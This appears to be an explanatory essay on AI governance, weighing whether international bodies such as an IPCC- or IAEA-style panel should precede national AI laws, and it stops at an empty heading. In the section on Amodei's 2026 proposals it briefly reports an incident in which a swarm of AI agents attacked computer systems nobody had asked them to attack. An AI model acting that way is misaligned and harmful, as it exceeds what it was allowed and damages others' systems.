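# Whether AI risk needs new international institutions before national rules

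## How the question arose and what it asks

A single country can regulate artificial intelligence by passing laws and enforcing them on the companies within its reach. Many countries can also work together to study AI, agree on standards or send inspectors. Most people who want AI regulated want some of both, but they disagree about the order. Supporters of the international-first view think an international body should exist before countries write most of their binding AI rules. Supporters of the national-first view think countries should pass and enforce their own rules before much effort goes into new international bodies. The dispute took this form in the last three months of 2023.

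### October to December 2023

In May 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies began talks on harmonizing AI governance. In June the European Parliament passed its draft of the EU's AI Act, and in July UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI watchdog. Bremmer and Suleyman listed these steps in their August 2023 essay, *The AI power paradox*, and quoted Senator Ted Cruz saying that the US Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing".

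On October 19 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an independent expert panel on AI. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), an opinion piece for the Financial Times, they wrote that lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of AI had to be fixed first, and that such a panel could fix it. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science, likely impacts and possible responses. The IPCC gathers published research rather than doing its own, and reports what scientists do and do not know.

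Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea in more detail. It called for a panel with experts from around the world, stable funding, a narrow focus on safety and security, and no power to regulate. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman and Schmidt had warned against lawmakers who "charge head first into over-regulating". The new proposal instead described a panel that would complement national initiatives and inform national decisions, and it did not ask legislators to wait for the panel.

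Both texts came out just before the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Marietje Schaake, a policy fellow at Stanford and former member of the European Parliament, had called the meeting a hastily assembled "prestige project" in a video preview, *Rishi Sunak's first-ever UK AI Safety Summit*. The summit drew 28 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) concentrates on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition shifts as models improve, and the frontier models of 2023 are now far behind the frontier. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and called for cooperation through existing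 forums. They also promised to develop domestic policies and accepted that these might differ from country to country.

The Bletchley summit produced a smaller version of the IPCC idea. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, attacked the proposal in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. Scully (2023), then the UK's technology minister, described a more modest plan to the UK Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, advised by representatives of the participating countries. Scully also announced a national AI Safety Institute to test models, and wanted a robust domestic framework to underpin any international agreement.

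Governments acted at both levels in the following weeks. President Joe Biden, who had recently issued an executive order on AI, agreed with President Xi Jinping in mid-November to open talks on its military use, and in early December EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the AI Act. Schaake's *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation*, published in Foreign Affairs that December, opens with these events. Schaake responded to the enthusiasm for global bodies by arguing that countries should first put their own rules in place. Someone who calls cooperation premature is objecting to its timing, and may well want it later.

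### What an international institution can do

In this debate, an international AI institution is a standing body, made up of several states or set up by them, that assesses AI, coordinates rules for it or enforces them. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by function. They found that most of the proposals were vague about what the institution would need to work. The seven models fall into four rough groups.

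Some proposed bodies would only assess AI risks. The usual model is the IPCC, whose motto is "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a global AI observatory of this kind. It would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the most important systems, and publish an annual report.

Three of the seven models are about coordination. States can use a forum such as the G20 to reach political agreement and settle on norms. They can align their regulations, as they do for air travel through the International Civil Aviation Organization. Or they can prepare for emergencies together, as central bankers and finance ministries do when they watch for threats to the financial system through the Financial Stability Board. One proposal that Maas and Villalobos describe, from Trager and colleagues, goes further than most.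 An international organization would certify each country's oversight of AI, and members would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate.

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have enforcement in mind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspection powers grew in stages over four decades, and a 1997 agreement strengthened its ability to verify what states report. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, with authority to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

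The remaining two models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, which pools research, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which spreads the benefits of a technology to countries that could not otherwise afford it. AI versions of these models can also be restrictive. In one, a multinational consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and everyone else would be under a moratorium above a set amount of computing power.

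Whether an institution should come before national rules depends on which of these functions it serves, because they rely on national law to very different degrees. A panel that summarizes research can start work before any country has an AI statute, but a body that certifies national oversight cannot start until countries have oversight to certify. An inspectorate needs states to have agreed by treaty on what inspectors will look for, and those states need some reason to let the inspectors in.

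Current proposals often combine several functions. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By mid-October, more than 30 countries had signed, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. The institution they want to explore would set standards, enable verification (checking that states and companies keep to an agreement) and convene governments when a model passes a capability threshold. The United States and China were not part of the initiative, according to The Hague Insider in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026).

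### Five approaches, of which two need a new institution

Founding a body is only one way to govern AI across borders. Maas and Villalobos set out five approaches:

1. Regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad. When companies or governments elsewhere adopt EU rules, for instance, people speak of a "Brussels Effect".
2. Apply the international law that already exists, such as human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the rules on when a state is responsible for harm.
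3. Adapt existing institutions. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* makes this case: the UN should start AI initiatives inside its present agencies instead of creating an organization without a specific mandate.
4. Create a new institution on an old model, such as the IPCC or the IAEA.
5. Create a wholly new kind of institution. One suggestion is "regulatory markets", in which governments license private firms to do the regulating.

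The October 2023 proposal belongs to the fourth approach. Its opponents could be relying on any of the first three, which is one reason the two sides so often misunderstand each other. Someone who rejects a new agency may strongly support international governance but prefer to give the work to an existing agency. Maas and Villalobos concentrate on new institutions, but they warn that states have lately tended to extend old norms and bodies rather than found new ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that by early 2024 the search for a single global agency had faded and many people expected a set of overlapping institutions.

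### What counts as national AI policy

National rules most obviously include new statutes. The EU's AI Act is harder to classify, since 27 countries make EU law together. It is grouped with national rules here because it binds companies directly, as a domestic statute does, and because both sides of the debate generally treat it as an alternative to a global body.

Enforcing older laws counts as well. "We didn't need AI to understand that discrimination is illegal," Schaake said in *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech* (2024), and she made the same point about antitrust law and national security. A government that prosecutes an employer over a biased hiring program is making AI policy, even if its parliament has never passed a law specifically about AI. This matters to whether international institutions or national rules should come first, because such laws existed long before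 anyone proposed an international panel.

Export controls let one government limit what its companies may sell abroad. Maas and Villalobos classify controls on AI chips as a national lever, since a country that holds a chokepoint in the supply chain can change what other countries are able to do without a treaty. A government's power over finished models can reach just as far. In June 2026, US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

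### Three meanings of "needed before"

The claim that the world needs an international body before national rules can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

One argument for creating international institutions first is that governments do not understand AI well enough to regulate it, and will not until an international panel informs them. Suleyman and Schmidt came close to making this argument in the Financial Times. If they were right, there would be a case for delaying legislation. The argument depends on what is already known, and on whether a national panel or an ordinary literature review could do the same job.

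It can also be a claim that national rules would be ineffective without the international body, however well informed their drafters were. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, reports the reasoning for this claim but does not share its supporters' optimism. The reasoning is that harms that cross borders, arms races and the misuse of openly available models are "unlikely to be addressed purely on a national level". Leicht is discussing institutions that would exist before very powerful AI does, which need not mean before national rules. Someone could want an inspectorate in place by the time such systems arrive and still be happy for national laws to come first.

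On the weakest reading, ministers and diplomats should give their limited time to the international body first, but parliaments can still legislate in the meantime. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this priority for the United States, while granting that diplomacy is prudent. It argues that American effort is better spent at home, and that a country with working rules of its own is more likely to seize a chance for cooperation when one comes.

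A legislator might propose a bill requiring AI developers to test whether new models help people create dangerous pathogens. She may reject the knowledge claim because she thinks she can learn plenty about what to test for from published research. She may also accept that her law will not be enough without an international agreement, because she expects a developer in another country to release an untested model that anyone can download. She can hold both opinions and still vote for the bill now, since a law that covers only some developers may be better than none. Asking her whether she supports the international body or national rules would therefore reveal little about her views.

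### The main positions

Supporters of the international-first view hold that AI's risks are too poorly understood, or too global, for countries to regulate well on their own.

Supporters of passing national rules first believe that governments know enough to act and that international cooperation will work better once countries have their own rules.

Some critics oppose new global bodies or treaties, either now or altogether. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) trust American leadership in innovation instead. The Brookings paper *Network architecture for global AI policy* favors the present decentralized efforts.

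Others do not choose which should come first. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents domestic regulation and international agencies as steps that reinforce each other.

As of December 2026, national laws and international bodies are both partly in place. The EU has its AI Act, and the UN has a scientific panel and a forum for all its members. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that European lawmakers broadly agree on global cooperation but are still fighting over the rules at home.

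## The case for creating an international body first

Two arguments support creating an international body before countries write most of their AI rules. The knowledge argument is that governments know too little about AI, so they need a panel to inform them, which would not need any powers. The coordination argument is that countries have to act together because none can keep out harm that begins abroad, or slow its own companies without falling behind a rival. This argument supports a body that can set limits and check that states respect them.

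People often defend one kind of international body with reasons that only support another. For example, Suleyman and Schmidt wrote in October 2023 that national measures "can only go so far", but nearly everything else in their article is about understanding AI.

### The knowledge argument

Suleyman and Schmidt did not write their reasoning out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Lawmakers do not understand what AI is, how fast it is developing or where its main risks lie.
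2. Lawmakers who regulate without that understanding will write bad rules.
3. An independent panel of experts can give them the understanding.
4. So the panel should come before the rules.

This was a reasonable worry in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Suleyman and Schmidt thought that calls to "just regulate" were as simplistic as calls to press on regardless. They wanted a minister to be able to find out which models existed, what each could do, who was using them and where the technology might be in three years.

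The proposal for a global AI observatory rests on much the same reasoning. In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues wrote that it is "impossible to regulate what governments don't understand" and that much about AI is deliberately kept opaque. They called the observatory the most feasible step to take before countries force new technologies into old legal categories. The argument continues in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, which likens today's AI policy to regulating road safety with no speed limits, no crash tests and no agreed definition of a car.

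### What the panel would have done

Suleyman and Schmidt signed the fuller proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) with five others: Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published the proposal; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation; and the historian Philip Zelikow.

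The panel would have collected and checked other people's research. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to do no primary research and make no policy proposals, because they thought either would create conflicts of interest. Computer scientists would run it, not diplomats or political appointees. Suleyman and colleagues described its early work as pure fact-finding, with regular evaluations of what AI could do, what risks it posed and when it might reach particular milestones. National safety institutes would run experiments, and the panel would publish the findings that held up. But where there was no agreed way to measure something, the panel would help develop one. Designing a good test for a dangerous capability is research, so this role fits badly with the ban on primary research.

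Much of the most advanced AI work happens inside companies, so the panel would need their help. Suleyman and Schmidt expected companies to start reporting to it before any law required them to. In return, the panel would protect their intellectual property. Once the panel existed, companies would be expected to share information with it. If a company refused full access, the panel would rely on public information. The signatories left open how to fund the panel for the long term, how to win broad international support and how to keep it out of politics.

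### Whether the rules have to wait

A panel that summarizes research can tell a lawmaker what experts already know, but much of the uncertainty about frontier AI concerns things nobody has measured. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed model testing in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found the science immature. Small changes to a test's wording can change a model's score a lot. A model that answers biology questions well may still be no use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. The UK's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. An international panel could usefully describe these gaps, but laboratories and national institutes would have to fill them.

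Some good evidence supports the claim that ignorance leads to bad rules. A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and legislators have mostly done this by the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶, as did SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected go as low as 10²¹. The highest of these thresholds is 100,000 times the lowest, and some researchers doubt that training computation is a good guide to risk.

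But the drafters seem to have expected to get the threshold wrong. All three texts gave an agency or official the job of revising it: the EU AI Office, the US Secretary of Commerce and California's Government Operations Agency. A badly chosen threshold still does some damage until it is revised. To show that rules should wait, Suleyman and Schmidt would have needed to argue that such mistakes are so harmful, or so hard to undo, that having no rule is better, but they did not.

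Some rules also give governments information. Eleven days after the Financial Times published the IPAIS proposal, Biden's order required developers to report to the US government on any training run above the threshold. IPAIS would have let companies decide what to report. If lawmakers lack information because companies withhold it, a legal duty to disclose looks like the better remedy, and a government can impose one without waiting for a panel. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which is a reason to put the duty in a statute.

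Whether a panel could supply impartial understanding depends on its design. Suleyman and Schmidt took the IPCC as their model but kept governments at a distance. A Carnegie Endowment paper from August 2024, by contrast, recommended that UN reports be written with deep involvement from member states, as in the IPCC, because this gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy and makes policymakers more willing to act. The paper warned that a purely technical process under the UN could water down the content on AI risks and still fail to win that legitimacy. It proposed that the UN cover a broad range of issues over a cycle of several years, while a separate body produces a narrow annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal sounds much more like that annual report than like the IPCC.

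Even careful experts have to choose what to count and what to call it. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the report from the panel the UN has since created treats language models as independent operators and overlooks the fact that companies make and sell them. This, it argues, makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Countries with no AI researchers of their own may have no other account to compare with the panel's. This is a reason to want several assessments rather than make all lawmakers wait for a single one.

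The knowledge argument is a good argument for creating an international panel, but a country could accept it in full and still pass a law without waiting for one. Even if lawmakers' ignorance leads to bad rules and a panel would help, the panel needs to come first only if it is the quickest way to learn and little harm occurs during the wait. The evidence dilemma concerns this second condition, since acting early and waiting both carry risks. A parliament can also learn by hiring technical staff, commissioning a literature review or funding a national institute, as Britain did within weeks.

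### Whether AI was ready for an IPCC

Another objection is that the proposal copied the IPCC without the scientific groundwork that preceded it. Scientists had been producing international climate assessments for nearly two decades before governments founded the IPCC in 1988. They therefore had shared data, agreed methods and practice at writing reports together before anyone asked them for a consensus. AI safety researchers in 2023 had little of this. On this view, a panel set up too early would either have no agreed findings to report or present a guess as a consensus.

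One reply is that AI is advancing too fast for a process that takes two decades. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) notes that an AI panel needs timely and adaptive reports, whereas most scientific panels cover slow-moving fields. A better reply is that researchers have since shown they can write such a report. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, about fourteen months after the Bletchley summit, with contributions from 33 countries. Experts did not have to agree on everything before writing it. They disagree sharply about how likely people are to lose control of AI, but a government still learns something from an accurate account of who thinks what and why.

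The objection is stronger against the hope that an AI panel would quickly have the IPCC's authority. Scholefield and colleagues discuss work by Huw Roberts and others, who doubt that states will agree to major new institutions soon. They would give an expert body a more modest, unofficial role, in which it would find goals that existing organizations share and help them exchange information.

The history of climate policy also gives the knowledge argument some support, though not for the sequence Suleyman and Schmidt had in mind. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis note that shared scientific understanding has been a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. States need to believe in the same danger before they will restrain themselves together, whereas a single state can regulate its own companies once it is convinced. There is therefore a stronger case for creating a panel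 before a treaty than before a domestic law.

### The coordination argument

Supporters of the coordination argument say that even a country whose lawmakers understand AI perfectly well cannot do enough by itself. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons, drawing on work by Robert Trager and others. First, AI chips pass through a global supply chain, so checking who uses them and for what will probably take several countries. Second, harm from AI does not stop at borders. Third, competing states may neglect safety unless they have agreed not to.

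Cross-border harm is easiest to see with models that anyone can download. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) recounts how Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had caught hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using their AI systems to improve cyberattacks. The companies could block those users and learn from their behavior. If the same hackers switched to a downloaded model, they could strip out its safety features and run it in secret, and its developer could not cut them off. Developers in Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States were all releasing such models, so no single government could have stopped the supply.

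Harris and Deb also argue that companies can escape regulation by moving, but their evidence for this is weaker. In 2023 Sam Altman threatened to pull OpenAI's products out of Europe over the AI Act, but he backed down after the European commissioner Thierry Breton treated the threat as a bluff. If anything, the episode suggests that a large market can regulate companies based elsewhere. The case of Mistral AI also suggests that regulation can affect what companies do. Mistral, a French company, lobbied hard against the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A few months after it became clear that the rules would apply, it released a new model through Microsoft instead of offering it for download. Harris and Deb suspect that the Act influenced this decision before it had come into force.

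They answer that a company like Mistral could still move somewhere more permissive, though it would lose the European market. That loss would matter a lot to a business with European customers, but little to a group that gives its models away or depends on another government for money. The coordination argument is therefore strongest for open models and state-backed projects, and much weaker for commercial services. Its claim about competition between states depends on the risk in question and on what each country gains from holding back.

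### A treaty that could pause development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which AI development would continue unless audits found a reason to stop it. Developers could train models above a set computing threshold only under strict oversight, including audits of the model, the company's information security and its risk management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

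Other treaty proposals in their review go much further than any national law. Under Tolga Bilge's draft, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ steps of computation, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act adds duties at 10²⁵ but lets development continue. It is hard to imagine a country imposing Bilge's limits on its own companies while its rivals did not, so people who think such strict limits are necessary have good reason to want a treaty.

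The conditional treaty still depends on national institutions. Auditors investigating the most serious risks may need to see a model's inner workings, and a safety institute may be able to get that access only for models built in its own country. Each member would therefore have to accept the others' results. In early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies. China had no official one, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did comparable work.

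A network of national institutes cannot exist before the institutes do, and an institute cannot inspect companies well if its access depends on their goodwill. Some domestic law would therefore have to come before the network, or at least at the same time. Scholefield and colleagues also leave labor markets, the environment and global inequality out of their proposal, so their argument gives governments no reason to delay rules on those issues.

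Scholefield and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers expect negotiation and ratification to be slow and consider a treaty infeasible for now because the United States, China and the EU have such different policies. If a treaty is necessary for controlling some risks but still years away, countries that wait for it before passing national rules would have neither in the meantime.

### Building institutions before a catastrophe

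Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, of the University of Southampton, were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. They think governments are more likely to build institutions too late, after a disaster, than too early. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), first published in the Straits Times on July 6, calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and reporting incidents, and provide a place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

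Chesterman and Hall argue that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than making repairs afterwards, and that the first AI crisis might be a cyberattack, a financial shock or something nobody has thought of. This supports creating the agency soon, but it does not show that the agency should come before national regulation, which they call "necessary but insufficient".

They also make what may be the best argument for the international-first view, although they do not present it as one. Most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI because they have no one who can examine a frontier model, so they will end up importing rules that other countries wrote without consulting them. The agency would, among other things, help governments build the capacity to regulate. A small country with no safety institute might need an international body before it can have good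 national rules. This is much less true of the United States, China or the EU, which have jurisdiction over most of the leading developers.

Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of willing countries, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, so that the United States and China could not delay the process. That makes the agency easier to found, but it does little about the race, because those two countries are the ones racing. Chesterman and Hall would dispute this emphasis on the race, since they see the main problem as one between governments and private companies, and they think governments everywhere share it.

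Harris and Deb, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose starting even faster by having charitable foundations pay for an Interim International AI Institution. Foundations can spend money now, while a permanent intergovernmental body could take years or decades to negotiate. Harris and Deb estimate that American foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programs between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The interim body would bring experts together, develop good practices, publish what it learned and coordinate conversations among governments.

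An institution like this would have no legal power over companies, and some governments would be wary of advice that private donors had paid for. Harris and Deb want it to talk to governments that are each drafting their own regulations, so that those regulations are less likely to conflict. It would lose much of its purpose if those governments stopped drafting until it was ready.

### What Amodei proposed in 2026

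Three years after signing the IPAIS proposal, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which companies improve AI. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

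Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He wrote that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order" and that some might be much harder than others. Even so, his list starts with individual companies and domestic regulation and ends with global coordination.

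Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. But Amodei, who in 2023 helped propose a panel to inform lawmakers, now thinks they should get on with legislating. He is also impatient with slow institutions, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. An organization of many states would presumably act more slowly than a single government.

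In the plan discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the coordination argument still limits how much a country can slow down. Under that plan, democracies can slow AI only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point China pulls ahead. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects that a "lead in AI" is too vague to calculate with. One country may have the best model while another has more robots and factories, and a lead on a leaderboard can vanish with the next release.

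Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei asks too little of international coordination (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Amodei suggests, among other measures, that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates that, even on generous assumptions, this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though the estimate is very uncertain.

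Lifland's alternative also starts with domestic action. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then a hard push for an international deal. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes a similar sequence. In Leicht's account, the industry agrees on a standard and on how to check compliance, the government makes the standard law so that no company can defect, and international agreement comes "eventually".

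The obstacle for all of them is that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. Singer thinks this may change if Chinese companies start to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, a trusted scientific panel could help the two governments coordinate after all, by giving them evidence that neither can dismiss as the other's propaganda.

### Whether company leaders gain from a panel

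Self-interest could also explain the 2023 proposal. Amodei ran Anthropic, Suleyman ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, and Schmidt had run Google. They asked for a panel with no power to regulate, to which companies would report voluntarily, and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to educate lawmakers before lawmakers did very much. Such a panel would have suited an AI company that hoped to avoid regulation for a few years very well.

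Dave Karpf has made a charge of this kind against Amodei's 2026 plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Banks take those supervisors seriously because a government can punish the bank.

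Karpf's point about penalties applies at least as strongly to IPAIS, although he was not writing about it. A company that reports to a panel voluntarily can leave out whatever embarrasses it, and the panel may never find out.

The charge is weaker as an argument against having a panel at all. People with something to gain can still be right, and the fact that three of the seven signatories run or have run technology companies is little evidence of whether lawmakers understood AI. The charge also fits the IPAIS proposal less well than it fits Suleyman and Schmidt's article, which warned about over-regulation. It fits Amodei's recent position rather badly, since the legislation he outlined in November would let the government block both commercial releases and internal training. A suspicious reader could reply that a market leader sometimes gains from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.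 Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company bends the rules to its own advantage.

The objection is right about voluntary reporting, the part of the 2023 design that most needed changing. A country with frontier developers could make the reports compulsory, penalize omissions, and send the results to whatever international panel exists by then.

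## The case for starting with national rules

Only a government can force a company to report on its AI models, which is one reason to start with national law. Supporters of this approach also argue that international talks take too long, that voters should have a say, and that a country with working rules has more to offer other countries. Some supporters want strict public regulation, while at least one would leave most of the work to private regulators.

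### What Schaake argued

Marietje Schaake's December 2023 Foreign Affairs article, *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation*, opens with initiatives ranging from a nonbinding code of conduct that the G7 had released to a law that EU lawmakers had agreed on. Schaake expected the law to reduce AI's risks and set a standard for the rest of the world.

Schaake also wrote that the people raising alarms about jobs, democracy and civil liberties had all recognized "the urgent need for government regulation", which treats the need for rules as common ground. The sufficiency argument goes further, to the claim that existing research, advocacy and reporting establish AI's risks well enough to justify rules now. Schaake came closer to this argument in the 2024 discussion that GZERO Media published, by saying that discrimination and antitrust laws still apply to AI. This implies that legislators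 can start from principles they already hold.

But Schaake did not oppose global institutions. Later that December, she and three colleagues argued in *What global AI governance must do* (Bremmer, Artigas et al., 2023) that AI demanded a coordinated global approach, which only the UN had the legitimacy to organize. The four formed the executive committee of the UN's advisory body on AI, and Ian Bremmer had signed the IPAIS proposal two months earlier. They also wanted objective assessments of AI to provide "a sound foundation for policy and regulation", a goal that sounds similar to Suleyman and Schmidt's.

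The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest. Bremmer and colleagues wrote that the regulatory frameworks emerging in different regions would need to be harmonized, which requires those frameworks to exist first. In a March 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, Schaake said that the UN had a "vital role", but also that oversight bodies would need new resources to enforce the EU's AI Act effectively. Schaake's priority seems to be binding law and a body able to enforce it.

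### The sufficiency argument

In premise form, the argument is:

1. Research, advocacy and reporting have already documented harms from AI systems in use.
2. Documented harm justifies rules to prevent it.
3. So governments can make rules without first creating a new body to find the facts.

People were defending the two premises months before the IPAIS proposal. On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that the letter ignored harms that were "real and present", including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They asked for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs.

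The research institute Data & Society followed on April 3 with *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), which referred readers to the DAIR statement for the harms and called on the government to enact enforceable rules urgently. It suggested starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in 2022. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, the institute's Sarah Myers West similarly said that hypothetical risks were a distraction from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

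All of them argued against the pause letter, and Data & Society also argued against industry self-regulation. The conclusion about a fact-finding body extends their reasoning to a proposal they were not discussing.

The extension works for some rules. Evidence that hiring software discriminates is a good reason to regulate that software, and no international panel needs to confirm the evidence first. But a legislator cannot use that evidence to decide whether to restrict a model that might help someone design a pathogen. The second premise justifies only rules against documented harms, so the conclusion covers only those rules, and a rule against a harm that has not happened yet needs some other justification.

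Kevin Frazier objects that people can know about a harm without knowing what to do about it. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* argues that research on AI risks should come before regulation, and that an international body would do this research better than a national or local one. "You need to get the order right," Frazier said on a Lawfare podcast, explaining that researchers should be able to bring regulators specific interventions to test and refine. A Noema article by one of the designers of the global AI observatory likewise calls the observatory "a necessary condition for more serious regulation in the future".

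This is a fair point about frontier models, where researchers still disagree about what a good safety test looks like. It is much less convincing for discrimination or fraud, which governments have regulated for decades. The disclosure rules that Gebru and colleagues proposed would also give researchers some of the information they need to design better interventions.

The sufficiency argument also does not show that existing laws are enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Fraud is already illegal, but the police would have to pursue each case separately, and the model's developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Ball concludes that rules must apply to developers as well as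 users.

### Who can make a company comply

The weakness of voluntary reporting, on which IPAIS would have relied, is also an argument for national law. Schaake told Project Syndicate that independent researchers could not properly study the effects of technology companies' policies because intellectual-property protections shielded most of the data. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants at the 2026 meetings generally agreed that they still needed more data on how AI performs in real use, but acknowledged that it was hard to collect. A government can order a company to produce such data, send in inspectors and fine it for refusing, whereas the British think tank Chatham House says international institutions "lack enforcement power".

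IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear plants because governments have agreed to let them in and can make the operators cooperate. Even then, the IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement, as Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international AI inspectorate would depend on national law in the same way, though a panel that only summarizes research would not.

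A new AI regulator could also have the legal power to inspect but lack the means to use it. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties have supported the controls, yet Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and its computer systems are out of date.

### The delay argument

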